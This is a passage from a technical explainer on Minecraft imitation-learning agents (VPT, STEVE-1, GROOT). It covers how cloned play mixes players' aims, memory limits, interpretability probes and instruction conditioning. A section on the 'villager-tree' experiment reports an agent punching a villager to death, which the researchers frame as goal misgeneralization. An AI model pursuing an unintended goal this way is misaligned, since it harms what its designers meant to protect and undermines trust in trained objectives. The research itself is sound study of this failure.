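A copy could also redraw its aim at every choice, acting as a gatherer one moment and an explorer the next. In the example, it would attack with probability 0.55 every time, whatever it had done before, so its chance of attacking ten times in a row would be 0.55¹⁰, or 0.25%. The ideal copy attacks ten times in a row in about 17% of runs, because half of its runs behave like a gatherer's, and a gatherer does so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

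The two copies have the same probabilities at the first tree and differ only in how their later choices depend on earlier ones. Measuring a model's action probabilities at a single moment therefore can't show whether it keeps an aim.

The copy can keep one inferred aim for a whole episode only if it has access to the evidence for that aim. VPT can attend directly to only the last 6.4 seconds. If a zombie attacks after the third hit on the tree and the fight takes ten seconds, the frames with the tree fall outside the context window. Without other evidence of gathering, the gatherers' share drops from 0.99 back to 0.50, and the copy leaves the tree it was chopping in 45% of such cases.

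Chopping usually leaves traces, though. Logs appear in the bar at the bottom of the screen, and a half-cut tree stays half cut. If gatherers were three times as likely as explorers to be carrying logs, the logs alone would keep the probability of another attack at about 0.73. The game world can therefore preserve evidence of the aim even if the network has no memory of it. Earlier frames can also affect later ones indirectly, but how long this lasts in practice would have to be measured.

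Losing an aim is not always a fault, because players change their minds too. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) models demonstrators as having a hidden intent, with some probability of switching to another during the task. In one example, people clear coloured blocks from a table, and different people start with different colours. An observer can see where a person stands but not which block the person means to take next. If the players in the tree example had a 5% chance of switching between gathering and exploring after each choice, the gatherers' share would level off near 0.94 however many attacks the frames showed. A run that turns from chopping to wandering could therefore come from a copy that faithfully imitates a distractible player, or from one that has lost the evidence of its earlier aim.

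### Button combinations that nobody chose

A similar problem arises within a single frame, because players press several buttons at once. Baker and colleagues give an example in which players either move forward and attack or move left and drop an item, with both pairs equally common. A network that decides on each button independently makes all 16 combinations of the four buttons equally likely. Players chose only two of these, so in 87.5% of frames the network does something that no player did, such as walking forward while dropping an item.

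The obvious remedy is to give every combination its own probability, but VPT's controls have 20 buttons and 11 steps on each of two mouse axes, which makes about 127 million combinations. The network's last layer would have needed more than 500 billion parameters, a thousand times as many as the whole foundation model. OpenAI cut the number by ruling out combinations that have no use. The character can move forward, back or neither, left, right or neither, and sprint, sneak or neither. It can select one of nine items or none. Using, dropping, attacking and jumping can each be on or off, the mouse can move or stay still, and the inventory key works only alone:

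$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8{,}641$$

(The paper prints 8,461, apparently with two digits swapped.) If the chosen combination includes mouse movement, a separate output picks one of 121 movements.

This design keeps forward with attack and left with drop, but it still chooses the mouse direction independently of the buttons. Suppose half the players circle a cow by stepping left and turning right, and the other half do the reverse. The network can then combine stepping left with turning left and lose sight of the cow. In OpenAI's comparison, models with the joint design gathered and crafted about as much as models with independent buttons, so wrong combinations within a frame probably don't keep the foundation model from making tools.

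### Small errors and unfamiliar situations

A real copy also makes mistakes, and in free play each mistake affects the frames that come next. In training, the network never had to recover from its own errors, and the data included recoveries only where players had made similar errors.

Lee and colleagues warn that when a model controls a body in a physical environment, even tiny deviations can lead to complete failure within tens of steps. If one action in a thousand took the character into a situation no player had been in, and nothing brought it back, 88% of 6.4-second stretches would pass without this happening, but only 30% of full minutes would.

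Minecraft is more forgiving than this. Many players have walked into a wall or stared at the sky, and the videos show what they did next. The foundation model can still swim and chop trees after long periods of play, so its errors don't accumulate until it stops functioning.

Gradual departures from how people play may matter more. After 40 minutes, most players in a survival series probably have tools, a chest and some shelter, while the foundation model hardly ever has even a crafting table. It therefore spends much of its time in a state that players usually leave within minutes, and the videos contain relatively little play from that state for it to copy. This could help explain why it doesn't catch up later in the hour.

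### When the copy's own actions mislead it

Ortega and colleagues describe a different problem, which arises when the demonstrators knew something that the copy does not. It would remain even if the network predicted people perfectly.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's games gives each box a probability of one half, which is correct for someone who can't see inside. But once the model samples "open box 1", it predicts a prize with certainty, because in every recording the expert's choice led to the prize. The correct probability is still one half, because the model chose at random, without the expert's knowledge.

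If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next, the mistaken and the correct updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation do(*a*) means the copy chose the action without observing θ. The correct update omits the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the copy learns about θ from the results of its action but not from the action itself.

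Ortega and colleagues also simulated a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. With the mistaken update, two of three copies settled on a wrong machine within 20 rounds. With the correct update, all three came to favour the best machine. Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities show why copies get stuck. Under the mistaken update, playing a machine multiplies the copy's odds that it is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Winning nothing divides those odds by only 3, so they still double after a losing round.

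The host of a Minecraft series may walk straight over a hill to reach a village found in an earlier episode. If the foundation model happens to start walking in the same way, the frames look like those of a player who knows the way, which makes further walking more likely. A viewer would see a determined journey, though the model has no information about what lies ahead. VPT does not receive its past actions as input, but this does little to prevent the effect, because the frames show the view moving and the hand swinging. The inverse dynamics model can infer most actions from such frames.

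The effect should be small where the screen shows everything that matters, as when a tree is right ahead. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about observations that reveal the demonstrator's task. The effect should be larger where players relied on memory, plans or places off screen. More videos or a larger network would not remove it. One remedy is to let the copy play while an expert supplies the right action at each step, but the foundation model learned only from recordings. None of the free-play tests by OpenAI or Google DeepMind isolates this effect, so its size in VPT is unknown.

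Hidden aims differ from hidden facts because a tree responds to being hit in the same way whether the player is a gatherer or an explorer. Under the "correct" update, the gatherers' share in the earlier example would therefore stay at 0.50, and the copy would attack each tree with probability 0.55, redrawing its aim at every choice. The update that gives the copy false knowledge about boxes also lets it stick to one player's aim.

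*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) discusses these self-suggested delusions and a second failure, in which a model avoids a good action because most of the demonstrators who took it went on to fail. The second failure concerns models that are asked for a particular outcome, so it does not apply directly to the foundation model, which receives no such request.

### Experiments with known aims

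Nobody knows what mix of aims the players in OpenAI's videos had. But in some smaller experiments, researchers created the mix themselves and could check how it affected the copy's behavior.

Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, recorded 600 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for each of four targets. They trained a copy on all the demonstrations together, without labels. In 400 trials, it reached the four targets 98, 18, 6 and 11 times, for a success rate of 33%. They describe this as nearly collapsing to a single mode. A copy that was told the target succeeded every time. They then trained a network that sorted the demonstrations into four categories on its own and held one category fixed for a whole trial, which raised the success rate to 98%. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information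 to separate the aims, and the plain copy failed because it had no memory or anything else to keep it on one target.

VPT has a few seconds of memory but no variable that stays fixed for an episode. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that memory and a choice among discrete actions can help a lot. In a simulated kitchen with up to four tasks to complete, a simple cloning network completed 0.18 tasks on average. The Behavior Transformer, which receives a series of past observations and chooses among groups of similar actions, completed 3.07, and the researchers' improved version completed 3.66. None of these models received a goal. But at pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, the simple network scored 0.65 out of 1 and the Behavior Transformer 0.39. The models also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain in the kitchen came from memory.

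Some reports of collapse concern a different training method. In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues mixed demonstrations of a two-legged robot running forwards, running backwards and jumping. Their baseline copy only jumped. With two targets for a robot arm, the baseline reached for just one, and with four it learned two. This baseline was trained to produce actions that a second network could not tell apart from the demonstrations, and a copy can do well at this while leaving out some of the behaviours.

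Behavioral cloning penalises such omissions heavily. If players split evenly between two actions, a network that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives them 0.999 and 0.001 has an average penalty of 3.45. Training therefore strongly pushed VPT to keep rare behaviours, and its flowers, dyes and pillars fit this. VPT is more likely to fail to stay with one aim during play than to have collapsed during training.

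### Three explanations and what they predict

The foundation model's play could have at least three explanations. The model may have one objective that it pursues in every world. It may copy the aims of different players, as the mixture formula describes. Or it may have only local habits, such as hitting nearby trunks and swimming when in water, with no aim connecting them.

| Situation | One consistent objective | Mixture of borrowed aims | Local habits |
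|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs from the same start | Runs reach the same kind of outcome by different routes | Runs divide into types, such as gathering and exploring | Runs vary without forming types |
| The model has just passed a tree | If the objective is wood, the model had a reason to pass, such as a better tree ahead | It is less likely to chop the next tree | It is as likely as before to chop the next tree |
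| Start in a desert | If the objective is wood, the model looks for trees | Some runs look for trees and others don't | The model does what players often do on sand, such as digging |
| A long fight interrupts the chopping | The model returns to the tree | It returns if its memory or the screen still points to gathering | It returns only if it happens to face the tree again |

The second row distinguishes borrowed aims from habits most directly. In the worked example, a copy with borrowed aims attacks a tree with probability 0.77 if it has just attacked one and 0.28 if it has just passed one. A copy with only habits attacks with probability 0.55 in both cases, as long as the screen looks the same.

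The difference between these two explanations depends on how long the model keeps an aim. A borrowed aim that disappears after six seconds is hardly different from a habit, and the model may keep some aims longer than others. A habit can also look like a lasting aim. In the open sea, the last few seconds nearly always show swimming, so the model can keep swimming out of habit for many minutes with no destination.

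A mixture can also look like a consistent objective if nearly all the players share an aim. Most people in survival mode avoid lava, so a good copy of any of them would avoid it too. Aims that vary between players, such as collecting wood or travelling far, are better for telling the explanations apart.

Total item counts are weak evidence of a player's aims. Seo and Unhelkar point out that models with different hidden intents can visit the same situations and take the same actions equally often. The order and timing of events are stronger evidence. If some of the foundation model's runs copied a determined toolmaker for the whole hour, those runs should contain planks soon after the first log. In Google DeepMind's test, the average time to the first planks was about 16 minutes longer than the average time to the first log. This gap fits habits or short-lived aims better than a toolmaking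 aim that lasts the whole episode, although a player collecting logs for a house might also carry them for a long time.

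## Can the model hold on to an aim for minutes at a time?

A proficient player needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table. VPT can attend to only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds at 20 frames a second, so the first hit on the tree leaves its context window long before the table is finished.

| Stretch of play | Actions | Context windows |
|---|---|---|
| One log | 60 | 0.5 |
| Crafting table, median proficient player | 970 | 7.6 |
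| Stone tools, median proficient player | 2,790 | 21.8 |
| Diamond pickaxe, when the diamond-pickaxe model succeeds | 3,600 to 12,000 | 28 to 94 |
| One free-play episode | 72,000 | 562.5 |

During training, the window covered about ten seconds of a player's time on average, because OpenAI had removed the idle frames. That is still far too short for most things people do in Minecraft. If the foundation model pursues an aim for minutes, either the network's stored states or the game world must carry that aim from one window to the next.

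### How far back the stored states reach

VPT has four transformer blocks, each of which uses stored results from earlier frames to process the current one. Baker and colleagues took this design from *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced it so that a language model could use text from before the segment it is processing.

The stored results themselves depend on still earlier frames. A result from 100 frames ago may contain information that an earlier block took from 100 frames before that. Information can therefore travel back by up to one window per block. *Argumentation Element Annotation Modeling using XLNet* (2023), a paper on text annotation, gives the maximum reach of such a design as the number of layers, *N*, times the segment length, *L*. For VPT this is

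$$N \times L = 4 \times 128 = 512 \text{ frames} = 25.6 \text{ seconds}$$

After about 26 seconds, a frame affects the network's calculations only through what it led the character to do. Making a crafting table takes nearly twice that long, even when done quickly.

The useful reach of the model's memory is probably shorter. Networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error back to the calculations that contributed to it. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains that Transformer-XL does not trace errors into the stored results of earlier segments. Training can improve how the network uses those results, but it doesn't directly teach the network to store information that will matter in the next segment. OpenAI probably trained VPT the same way, since Baker and colleagues write that frames attend to stored results from "past batches". The network could still pass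 information from one segment to the next, because it learns to pass information along within a segment and uses the same parameters throughout.

### Tests of the diamond-pickaxe model's memory

Jucys and colleagues tested the memory of the diamond-pickaxe model, which has the same design as the largest foundation model but half the width. They replaced only the 50th frame of an episode with a picture of the open inventory. One of the model's 64 attention heads, the parts that select which earlier frames to use, then concentrated on the inserted frame for most of the time that frame stayed in the window. After it had left the window, the action probabilities still differed, but only by about 0.1%, so the stored states carry some information beyond the window.

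A stray menu picture has little bearing on what to do next, and a more important event might have a larger effect. But a change of 0.1% is tiny compared with the change an aim should produce. In the earlier example, gatherers attacked a tree with probability 0.9 and explorers with probability 0.2.

In another test, Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 frames in a row with plain red while the diamond-pickaxe model was facing a tree. When the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking was back near 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities for turning the camera took much longer to recover. This could mean that the model needs its memory to decide where to look, but not to keep chopping a tree in front of it. However, the red frames stayed in the model's memory window for another 6.4 seconds and may have disturbed it more than the missing memories did.

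The most drastic test reset the diamond-pickaxe model's memory at every step, leaving only the current frame. The model barely reached a tree, chopped one log with great difficulty and never crafted anything. This shows that the model depends on its memory, but not that the memory contains an aim. Dragging a plank into a crafting square takes several coordinated mouse movements, and a single frame doesn't show which way the cursor was moving. Cutting the memory to one or three seconds would help show whether the model needs it to coordinate movements or to keep track of an aim.

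### Which earlier frames the model uses

Jucys and colleagues also plotted the diamond-pickaxe model's attention over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, from the first tree to a stone pickaxe. The model's attention heads always drew on the last three or four frames, and some also kept drawing on a few older key frames. These included frames showing a block of dirt or cobblestone breaking, and the message that appears when a player first makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the key frames help the model recognise which part of the task it has reached, but call this speculative.

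One head in the last block looks more like it tracks a short-lived aim. Its output changes when the model has finished a step and needs the crafting table menu. The change lasts while the model selects the table, jumps, places the table underneath itself and opens it, and it recurs the next time the model needs the menu. The change might represent the aim of opening the table, or it might only accompany a practised series of movements. Disrupting this head just before the model places a table would be a way to find out.

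Attention to a frame does not prove that the frame matters for the next decision. Another head mostly attends to every fourth frame, and did so even when the researchers showed the model the same picture 1,000 times.

### How the world can replace memory

The diamond-pickaxe model can finish a task of up to ten minutes because much of the information it needs is on the screen. If the bar at the bottom shows a stone pickaxe but no iron one, the next step is probably to find iron. The model also copes when items are in unusual slots, or in a part of the inventory that is visible only when the menu is open. Jucys and colleagues take this as a sign that it uses its memory. Another explanation is that the model regularly opens its inventory, for example after attacking a tree, and so sees the hidden items again.

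Jucys and colleagues started the diamond-pickaxe model with enough logs for a crafting table. The model normally begins by chopping a tree, but in most of these episodes it turned the logs into planks and carried on from there. This shows it responding to what it already has, not just running through a fixed opening. On the first try, however, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

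A choice can also last because of where the character is looking. In about 100 runs, Jucys and colleagues gave the diamond-pickaxe model a choice between two villagers under leaves, one on each side. It went to each about half the time, though in a few runs it ran past both towards real trees, and in one it turned around and went away. Once the character has turned left, the left villager is near the centre of the screen and the right one may be out of view. The model can then keep heading for the left villager without any memory of the choice.

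Gathering wood leaves traces on the screen, but some aims leave fewer, and a plan to return to a cave two minutes away may leave none. Baker and colleagues report that the diamond-pickaxe model returns to crafting tables it has placed, but they don't say after how long. The table may still have been in view, or the model may have left it only seconds before.

On-screen evidence of past actions, such as logs in the hotbar, also helps the foundation model less than the reward-trained model, because it shows what the character has done but not why. The reward-trained model nearly always uses logs for the next step towards a pickaxe, whereas the players in the web videos used them for many different things.

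### A tree or a diamond?

In another experiment, Jucys and colleagues gave the diamond-pickaxe model an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. During training, the model had received about 20 times as much reward for a diamond as for a log. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

Two runs provide almost no evidence about a preference, because one tree in two tries is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Choosing the tree also doesn't prove that the model ignores diamonds, since it could chop the tree and then mine the ore. The reward training discounted future rewards by 0.1% per action, so spending 60 actions on a log first would lower the diamond's value by only about 6%. It is more informative to see whether the model mines the ore afterwards.

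### The villager under the leaves

The diamond-pickaxe model sometimes attacked villagers, peaceful computer-controlled characters in the game, when they stood under trees, but it stopped when they ran away. In their best-known experiment, Jucys and colleagues replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, put leaves and logs above it, and held the villager in place with four invisible blocks. The model went for this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

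Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. It is not obvious what the unintended goal would be. Killing villagers is unlikely to be the goal, because the model stopped attacking those that ran away. If the goal was to collect wood, the reward training was meant to teach it, and the model's mistake was taking a villager for a tree trunk. The punching could also be explained without a goal, if a brown upright shape under green leaves is enough to make the model press the attack button.

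There is some evidence that the model visually confuses the villager with a tree. When Jucys and colleagues visualised part of the diamond-pickaxe model's image processing, the two were not clearly distinct. But the model doesn't treat them identically. In a preliminary test, the researchers let it attack only when it gave the attack button a probability of at least 99%. It then did not attack the villager but still chopped a tree.

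Other observations also fit the idea that a trigger sets off the behavior. In one run, the diamond-pickaxe model attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, although the inventory was empty. The researchers also measured the difference in the network's internal activity between a picture of a tree and a picture of an empty field. When they added three times this difference to the network's activity during play, the model kept punching the air with no tree in sight. When they subtracted it, the model did not punch a tree right in front of it. If adding the difference had strengthened a desire for wood, the model might have looked for trees instead of punching the air. However, the method is crude, and adding the difference also made the model lose other abilities.

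Even the model's approach to the villager-tree is hard to interpret, because there were real logs above the villager. In one recorded run, the diamond-pickaxe model hit the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop those logs. It might have noticed that the villager gave no wood, but three seconds is also how long a log takes to chop, and the model usually looks up for the next log afterward. A trigger is enough to explain the punching, but not how the model gets from a tree to an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, so the model could still be pursuing a larger goal with the help of such triggers.

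### Searching for aims inside the network

Jucys and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Mining the diamond miner* (Joseph, Zholus and colleagues, 2023), which, judging by its title, also examined a diamond-seeking version. Joseph and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its average, one head at a time. Doing this to one head in the first block clearly changed the model's preference for attacking over other actions but did not affect how well it completed its task.

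Jucys and colleagues ran a finer version of this test on the diamond-pickaxe model. For each frame of a 15-second recording, they set each of the heads' 8,192 outputs to zero in turn. This had a noticeable effect only when the model was already unsure whether to attack. Both studies found parts of the network that influence whether the model presses a button, but neither tested whether the network represents an aim such as getting wood.

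A common way to look for such a representation is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Apparently no one has published a study that probes any version of VPT for aims. The closest evidence comes from much simpler worlds. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a certain order. One world was a grid, and the other had a simulated four-legged robot. As with VPT, the training data did not include the agents' goals.

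In the grid world, linear probes on the network's internal activity could identify which location the agent was heading for. Their predictions became more certain as the agent's movements revealed more about its destination. Kobayashi and colleagues then inserted small controllers into the middle of the network, one for each destination. By switching these on in the right order, they got the networks to complete longer sequences of destinations than any in the training data.

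This shows that a network can come to represent aims by learning to predict actions. That makes it more plausible that the foundation model does so too, but the conditions were much easier. The agents had a few separate destinations, while Minecraft players have many overlapping aims. The networks also learned to predict what the agents would observe next, which the foundation model did not. And a network that represents an aim at one moment may not be able to keep it for minutes.

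Research on robots offers a partial comparison. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes could tell from the internal activity of OpenVLA, a robot control model, whether one object was resting on another. The probes detected a fact about the present scene, not an aim. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that the internal states of such models may not form clean concepts. Even if a probe failed to find "get wood" in VPT, the aim might still be there in a less tidy form.

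### Which findings apply to the foundation model?

The foundation model has the same four blocks and 128-frame window, so it also can't keep an aim inside the network for more than about 26 seconds. It probably relies heavily on the last few frames too, since any version needs them to move a cursor or follow a moving animal.

The finding about key frames is less certain to carry over to the foundation model. Reward training favoured tracking progress towards the diamond pickaxe because later rewards depended on it, whereas the foundation model's training favoured tracking progress only where this helped predict a player's next action. The villager result could carry over if the confusion came from the web videos, but no one has reported the test on the foundation model. Jucys and colleagues also examined only one trained diamond-pickaxe network, and they warn that another training run might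 produce one that reacts differently to the villager.

The short context window alone can't explain why the foundation model rarely makes a crafting table in free play, because the diamond-pickaxe model has the same short memory and stays on course for dozens of windows. Rewards aren't essential for this either, since the house-building model learned only by cloning and still gets as far as stone tools, which takes a proficient player about 22 windows. The foundation model could in principle do the same whenever the screen shows what to do next, but it lacks training in which the same things on the screen nearly always lead to the same next step.

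## Can a text or video instruction pick one aim out of the mix?

An instruction could specify an aim that the screen doesn't show. A player with logs in the hotbar may want to make a pickaxe, a house or a campfire, and the sentence "I'm going to make a house" narrows this down. If the network receives the sentence with every frame, the aim also stays in the context window.

This makes steering a test of whether free play blends the aims of different players. In the mixture formula, an instruction *c* changes the share of each kind of player but not what each kind does:

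$$P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, c) = \sum_g P(g \mid o_{1:t}, c)\; P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g)$$

If free play is a blend of separable aims, naming one should shift play towards it. Suppose gatherers are nine times as likely as explorers to say "I'm going to chop wood". With equal numbers of both, as in the earlier example, this sentence raises the gatherers' share from 0.5 to 0.9 and the probability of attacking the first tree from 0.55 to 0.83. After a long fight with a zombie, the share returns to 0.9 instead of 0.5.

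To run this test, researchers have to give the foundation model an input for instructions and train it to use that input, which changes the model they want to study.

### Seven sentences

OpenAI made a first attempt at text instructions using what players said in its web videos. About 17,000 hours of these videos had closed captions, in which players sometimes announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues cut the captioned videos into 30-second chunks and paired every frame in a chunk with that chunk's captions, plus one line before and one after. An OpenAI language model converted this text into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small new network processed the numbers and added the result to VPT's representation of each frame, just before the transformer blocks.

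The researchers fine-tuned the middle-sized foundation model this way for four passes through the captioned videos. (They give its size as 220 million parameters here and 248 million elsewhere.) They then ran the text-conditioned model for 1,000 five-minute episodes with each of seven sentences and compared the results.

| Sentence | Result compared with the other sentences |
|---|---|
| "I'm going to explore" | Travels farther from the start |
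| "I'm going to find water" | Travels farther, collects less wood |
| "I'm going to chop wood" | Collects more oak logs |
| "I'm going to collect seeds" | Collects more seeds, also travels more |
| "I'm going to collect dirt" | Collects more dirt |
| "I'm going to dig as far as possible" | Collects more dirt |
| "I'm going to make a house" | No convincing extra steps towards a house |

The side effects mostly make sense. Baker and colleagues suspect that the model collects less wood in the "water" runs because no trees grow in water. In the "wood" and "seeds" runs, it also picks up slightly more dirt, probably because a swing at a trunk or grass can easily hit the ground.

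The researchers could not get the model to gather flowers or hunt animals by instruction, though the foundation model does both in free play. If it picked flowers because it had borrowed a flower gatherer's aim, naming that aim should have made it pick more. But Baker and colleagues point out that both activities are less common than gathering dirt, wood or seeds, and that hunting is much harder. Captions are also a loose guide to aims, since a player may be thanking their subscribers during the half minute in which they pick a flower. The failures are therefore only weak evidence against a separable flower-gathering aim.

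### Asked for wood, it makes stone

In another test, Baker and colleagues gave the text-conditioned model an open crafting window and various materials, and told it which item to craft. The instruction had no significant effect on which item it crafted. When the model had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the model follows what players usually craft next with those materials. A player who can make a stone pickaxe rarely wants another wooden one. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model prefers better tools.

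The mixture formula shows how this habit can outweigh an instruction. Suppose 95% of players in this situation make the stone pickaxe, and the words "wooden pickaxe" are ten times as common among the other 5%. The odds of making the wooden one are then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.53$$

This is a probability of about 34%, so a model that copied the players perfectly would still make the stone pickaxe about two times out of three. In the training data, the text is only a clue to what a player will do, and what is on the screen can be a much stronger clue. The stone pickaxe therefore shows that the network had not learned to treat the text as a command, but not that the model has an objective of its own.

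### How STEVE-1 learns from outcomes

STEVE-1, the instruction-following model from 2023, avoids the problem of loose captions by labelling play with what happened next. It uses MineCLIP, a separate network trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP converts a short clip or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to clips and texts that match.

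Lifshitz and colleagues pick random moments in a recording of play, between 15 and 200 frames apart. For each one, MineCLIP produces an embedding of the 16 frames that end there, which is less than a second of play. They then attach this embedding, as the "goal", to every frame since the previous chosen moment. If a trunk breaks at one of these moments, the frames in which the player walked up to it and started hitting it all get the goal "trunk breaking". This method, called hindsight relabelling, doesn't require knowing what the player wanted, and accidental outcomes get the same kind of label as those the player worked towards.

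The network then trains by behavioral cloning as before, except that it receives the goal embedding *z* along with the frames:

$$-\log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t})$$

After this training, a user can show the model a clip of someone chopping a tree, and it predicts what a player about to reach that outcome would do. For written instructions, Lifshitz and colleagues trained another network to turn text into a plausible clip embedding. They started from 2,000 clips they had labelled by hand, totalling only 27 minutes of play.

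The recordings came to 54 million frames, or about a month of play. Contractors produced 39 million of them while building houses or trying to get a diamond pickaxe, and VPT models produced the other 15 million. To make the models' play more varied, the researchers picked two versions for each episode and switched between them at random, about once every 50 seconds on average. They also reset the model's memory at random, and turned the character to face a new direction about every 38 seconds.

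According to the STEVE-1 paper, the turns that interrupt play add examples of the agent spontaneously changing tasks, which makes it easier to steer later. STEVE-1's ability to drop one activity for another therefore comes partly from these interruptions. It doesn't show that the foundation model moves between distinct aims on its own, particularly since four of the five VPT versions used were fine-tuned.

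### Subtracting the usual behaviour

Even after this training, the model often ignored its goal and did what it would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. In 10% of the training examples, they left out the goal, so that the same network also learned to play without one. During play, the network computes its scores for each action twice, once with the goal and once without, and combines them:

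$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\, f_\theta(o, z) - \lambda\, f_\theta(o)$$

Logits are the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

$$p(a) \;\propto\; p(a \mid o, z)\left(\frac{p(a \mid o, z)}{p(a \mid o)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The fraction is above 1 for actions that the goal makes more likely and below 1 for the rest. Raising it to the power λ exaggerates the difference. Suppose the network attacks with probability 10% without a goal and 15% with the goal "chop wood". With λ = 6, the value Lifshitz and colleagues used for text, the attack probability rises to about 74%.

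With guidance, the model collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did without guidance (λ = 0). It collected wood and dirt best when λ was between 5 and 7.

λ = 0 is the more relevant setting for the question of borrowed aims, because it comes closest to the formula's $P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g)$, the behaviour of players with a given aim. At λ = 6, the model favours actions that distinguish wood gathering from ordinary play, so it may chop more persistently than any player in the recordings. STEVE-1's headline results are therefore a good measure of control, but they don't reliably show how distinct the aims were to begin with.

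### STEVE-1's results

Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with an uninstructed VPT, which was the early-game model, and with OpenAI's text-conditioned model.

| Measure | STEVE-1 relative to the early-game model | STEVE-1 relative to OpenAI's text-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Wood collected | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times | 8.1 times |
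| Distance travelled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

The factor for wood may be the smallest of the three because the early-game model already chops many trees. The baseline collects hardly any dirt, so a ratio such as 75 is easy to reach. The samples are also small, with ten episodes of two and a half minutes per instruction. OpenAI's model had five minutes per episode, so the comparison with it probably understates STEVE-1's lead.

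The wording of the instruction also matters. "Get dirt" yielded 9.2 blocks on average, while a string of five similar phrases yielded 26.7. *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller lead for STEVE-1 over OpenAI's text-conditioned model on dirt, 10.0 blocks to 9.2, but a similar lead on wood, 11.0 logs to 2.6.

When the instruction had nothing to do with an item, STEVE-1 collected less of that item than VPT did without instructions. A mixture of aims would produce this pattern, because an instruction that selects, for example, the aim of picking flowers would exclude the aim of gathering wood. But the pattern could also arise because guidance suppresses behavior the goal doesn't call for, and because the baseline is a different model with its own bias towards wood.

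STEVE-1 can also do some things that OpenAI's text-conditioned model could not. When asked, it breaks flowers, though less reliably than it does other tasks, and attacks a cow or sheep if it is already close to the animal and looking at it. The captions or the training method were therefore at least partly responsible for the earlier failures with flowers and hunting.

STEVE-1 follows instructions over short stretches of play. It almost never succeeded when asked directly for planks or a tower. It did better when Lifshitz and colleagues planned the steps for it. When they told it to gather logs and then switched the instruction to planks halfway through the episode, it succeeded 70% of the time, and with dirt first and then a tower, it succeeded 50% of the time. In training, its goals were at most ten seconds ahead, and performance tended to drop when the researchers extended this limit.

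The model can also follow the wrong feature of a goal. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal of any kind. When a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the model avoided breaking blocks.

### How GROOT infers a goal from a video

STEVE-1's goals describe an outcome but may not show how to reach it. A picture of a finished house, for example, doesn't show how to build one. GROOT, the later model behind the example of the player with the axe, takes its instruction from a whole video of someone playing.

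Cai and colleagues train two networks together. The first, an encoder, watches a complete stretch of play and condenses it into a goal embedding *g*. The second, the policy, sees only the frames up to the present and has to predict the player's next action with the help of *g*. In the example, the encoder has seen whether the player goes on to chop the tree or walk past it, so training rewards it for putting that information into *g*. The training penalty has two parts, which the researchers weight and add up:

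$$\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_\tau D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(g \mid o_{0:T}) \,\|\, p_\theta(g \mid o_{0:\tau})\big)$$

The first part of GROOT's training loss is the usual cloning penalty. The second part grows when the goal that one encoder, $q_\phi$, infers from the whole video differs from the goal that another encoder, $p_\theta$, infers from the earlier frames alone. This discourages encoding every detail of the video in *g*. To use GROOT, a person supplies a reference video, and the policy acts on the resulting embedding in a new world.

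GROOT's embeddings group play by activity, even though its training doesn't specify the aims. Cai and colleagues took 1,000 clips of each of seven activities, including chopping trees, hunting and trading with villagers. The clips' embeddings were mixed together before training but clustered by activity afterwards, with some overlap, such as between activities that both involve a lot of attacking.

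Another experiment used a single instruction made by joining a clip of tree chopping to a clip of hunting. GROOT then collected wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, each at about 60% of the rate it reached with the matching clip alone. The test covered only ten episodes, but it shows why free play is hard to interpret. To someone who hadn't seen the instruction, an agent with two blended aims would look like one that responds only to whatever is nearby.

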